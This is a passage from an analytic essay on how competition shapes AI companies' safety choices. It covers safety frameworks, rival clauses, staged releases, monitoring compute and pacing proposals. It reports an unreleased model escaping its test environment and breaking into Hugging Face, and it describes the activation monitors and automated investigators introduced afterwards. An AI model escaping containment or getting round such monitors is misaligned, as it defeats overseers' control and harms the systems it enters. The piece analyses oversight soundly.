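OpenAI was also selective about which risks it prioritized. Fortune (2025) reported that the company made tests of whether a model could spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. The same revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* made AI self-improvement a separate category that the company must track. A company that dropped its least efficient precautions first might make these changes. But OpenAI said it changed the testing requirement because persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm, and it didn't say how much the tests reduced performance.

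### Staff and compute

Staffing changes are harder to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even a confirmed reorganisation would be weak evidence about s, because the same people may do the same work in other teams.

There are better figures for how much compute safety measures use. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes the monitoring that the company then introduced. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators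 that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models.

Constantin (2026) calls the compute used for monitoring "a fifth of the machine" in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but the 20% applies only to the compute used by the monitored work. If that work used 30% of a company's compute, monitoring it would use another 6%.

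Before the breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous, and left out some training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. A company on a concave frontier would behave this way, since the first hours of monitoring remove the most risk. But if it misjudges which activities are riskiest, it ends up inside its frontier, with less safety than it could have at the same level of capability. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

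EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use with tools. The company increased its safety effort although nothing suggests that competition had eased. The more obvious change was that its own models seemed more dangerous. In the example race, that is closer to a rise in L than to a fall in m, so the episode is poor evidence of how companies respond to competition.

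### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has independent experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received grades in the D range.

The two groups differ, but neither is at an extreme, which is weak evidence against the linear prediction. The index combines dozens of indicators, so a company that fully adopted half of the practices and ignored the rest would get a middling grade despite making only all-or-nothing choices. Some indicators also reward companies for publishing information, so a company could improve its grade by disclosing more about its system without making it any safer.

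### Releasing, restricting and withholding models

AI companies have found many ways to release a model partially instead of fully releasing or withholding it. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is the best-documented case.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules |
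| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra did have critical cyber capabilities, and set out stronger safeguards for its release |
| By 11 September | Had launched Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that "Critical" here means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI took at most five weeks from the first warning to the launch.

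OpenAI slowed down without stopping, so its restraint was partial overall, but it resulted from many all-or-nothing decisions. OpenAI reviewed its research activities one at a time, starting with safety research, and let each resume only once it met the new security rules. Similarly, if a company pauses 40 of its 100 equally important projects, it runs at 0.6 of full speed overall, although each project is either running or stopped.

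Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety for the first time, and that its own policy had committed it to a pause once a model reached the critical level. A written rule with a threshold produces a sudden change whatever the shape of the safety–capability tradeoff, so the suddenness of the pause isn't evidence that the tradeoff is linear.

Anthropic restricts models by user. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had earlier limited Mythos to a small group of partners, such as banks and big technology companies, and then added another 150 organisations, according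 to Fortune (2026). A company can adjust access in small steps by changing the number of organisations that have it.

This arrangement probably also moves the frontier outwards, because safeguards most hinder people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. If safeguards make a model 30% less useful to security researchers, who are 5% of customers, and 1% less useful to everyone else, the average loss is 2.45%. Exempting the researchers removes about three fifths of that loss. The added risk depends on how well the company checks applicants and whether thieves can take over exempt accounts.

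Companies can also keep a model for internal use. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios (2026) reported in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

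Withholding a model from customers is far from full safety. The model still adds to performance if it helps its developer build the next one, and it can still escape, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Measuring caution by counting releases would make withholding a model look extremely cautious, even though the company might be giving up only some revenue.

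### What companies have promised to do if a rival goes ahead

Safety frameworks are company policies that specify which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given capability level. Some also describe how the company would respond if competitors were less careful, and these are the closest published equivalent to a best response in a race model.

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company has been rewriting it since August 2026. If a rival releases a highly capable system "without instituting comparable safeguards", the framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

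This would loosen safety one area at a time, so a rival's carelessness about cybersecurity wouldn't affect the rules for biology. But the drop within an area could be large. If OpenAI's safety level were 0.9 and a rival released a system at 0.4, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to 0.41 at once. Whether the condition about overall risk would prevent this depends on how the two companies' risks combine. If the least careful developer determines the danger for everybody, as in Polborn's model, the drop adds no risk. If each company's system carries its own independent risk, the chance that neither causes a disaster falls from 36% (0.9 × 0.4) to 16% (0.41 × 0.4), and the condition should rule out the drop.

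Two companies that both followed this clause couldn't keep pushing each other to lower safety, since neither could go below the other's level. The lowest safety level in the industry would fall only if a company without such a clause lowered it. This differs from the gradual process that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team keeps responding to the other's cuts. The clause's main weakness is that each company judges for itself whether it is still the more protective one.

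Rivals can also influence OpenAI through a less noticed part of the framework. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. This could gradually lower requirements without the public announcement required under the clause about rivals.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause, as PC Gamer reported. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026),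 Anthropic instead promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version effective from July 2026, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had also clarified in the spring that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Under the old rule, Anthropic would continue until it reached a threshold and then stop, whatever rivals did. Under the new one, restraint depends on having a lead, so the promise to delay is weakest when the race is closest. This resembles Emery-Xu and colleagues' result that a leader takes more care the further ahead it is.

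The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. It says that some safeguards do society little good unless all relevant developers use them, and that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Read literally, the second point applies to whole protocols, so it leaves room for the company to drop them all at once.

These clauses show that the companies want their level of safety to depend on their rivals', although none of the clauses measures a safety–capability frontier. The example race assumes there is no such dependence, so models with several equilibria are more relevant to real companies.

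### Fixing one margin and leaving others free

Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 would limit this competition, and each affects a different part of a developer's choice. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns oversight, which Gan divides into four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

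Writing the four layers into law would make them binding, but companies could still respond to better safeguards by developing AI faster, as labs do in Gan's model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests that after building a much stronger model, a company should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and give the government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

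A test that takes 50 days normally puts a company 50 days behind. If every company had to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, the same test could run during the wait and cause no extra delay. The safety–capability frontier would therefore start with a flat stretch, where more testing barely reduces performance. After day 60, each extra day of testing would set a company back as much as before, so many companies might wait only the legal minimum.

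The wait would slow development by less than its full length if companies could keep working during it. Suppose a new generation of models takes 180 days to build, and the law adds a wait of 90 days. If all work stopped during the wait, each generation would take 270 days. If the company could continue at half speed using its older model, each would take 225 days. Companies might also try to avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as a much stronger model.

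In OpenAI's 30 November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This is close to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms advance only as fast as a safety threshold rises. The proposal doesn't restrict any company until someone settles where the first limit should be and what evidence a company would need to pass it, and OpenAI hasn't specified either.

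*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already raised with staff the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause in September. Rival companies' requests for common rules are weak evidence about the shape of the safety–capability frontier, because developers gain from an agreement whether the frontier is linear or a concave quarter circle.

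### Other reasons for partial safety

Companies might take some precautions and not others even if their safety–capability tradeoffs were linear. The most obvious reason is that a legal minimum can stop safety from falling to zero. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Governments also intervene in individual releases. Lawfare (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

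Companies' safety frameworks have also influenced the law. According to GovAI, eleven more companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A precaution that looks like legal compliance in 2026 may therefore have begun as a company's own choice. OpenAI also states that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so regulation can't fully explain the precautions companies take.

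Some safeguards are part of the product that customers want. A bank that gives an AI access to its systems wants to know that it won't do anything unauthorised. Such precautions raise performance, so a company would adopt them even if it didn't care about disasters. Limited hardware can also lead a company to restrict access in ways that look like caution. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, which Siddiqui attributes to a shortage of compute. Treating all access restrictions as safety measures would misclassify this one.

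Staff can push a company to an intermediate level of safety if managers concede just enough to stop them from leaving. Siddiqui links OpenAI's interest in a pause to resignations, public warnings from former researchers, and the security incidents. A company responding to well-informed staff may choose efficient precautions, while one worried about its reputation may prefer visible ones.

### What a few companies can show

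The companies' conduct is evidence against the simplest linear race model, in which developers choose full safety or none. No leading developer has dropped every precaution or stopped development. Their cuts have been selective, and their restrictions have varied in extent. But partial safety can also come from a prize that a disaster would destroy, a legal minimum, or many separate all-or-nothing decisions.

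An outsider also can't tell from partial safety how curved a frontier is. At m = 0.25 in the example race, an outsider with no exact measure of safety could easily confuse developers on the quarter circle with developers on the nearly straight frontier (k = 1.1), where safety falls much faster as m rises. An outsider can clearly tell the two apart only when competition changes, and since 2023 the models' capabilities, the available safeguards and the law have changed along with it.

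Because the half a dozen companies watch and copy one another, they also provide much less evidence than independent companies would. If three of them shorten their testing in the same year, the cause could be tighter competition, a better testing method that all three adopted, or one company following another.

A compulsory wait before release would be a better test of competition's effect, particularly if its length changed over time. Lengthening it from 60 days to 90 would let companies test for another month with little competitive disadvantage, without making the models any more dangerous. If companies used the month for tests they had previously skipped, they had probably skipped them because of competition. The number of serious problems found in each additional week would then give a first estimate of how quickly the returns to testing diminish.
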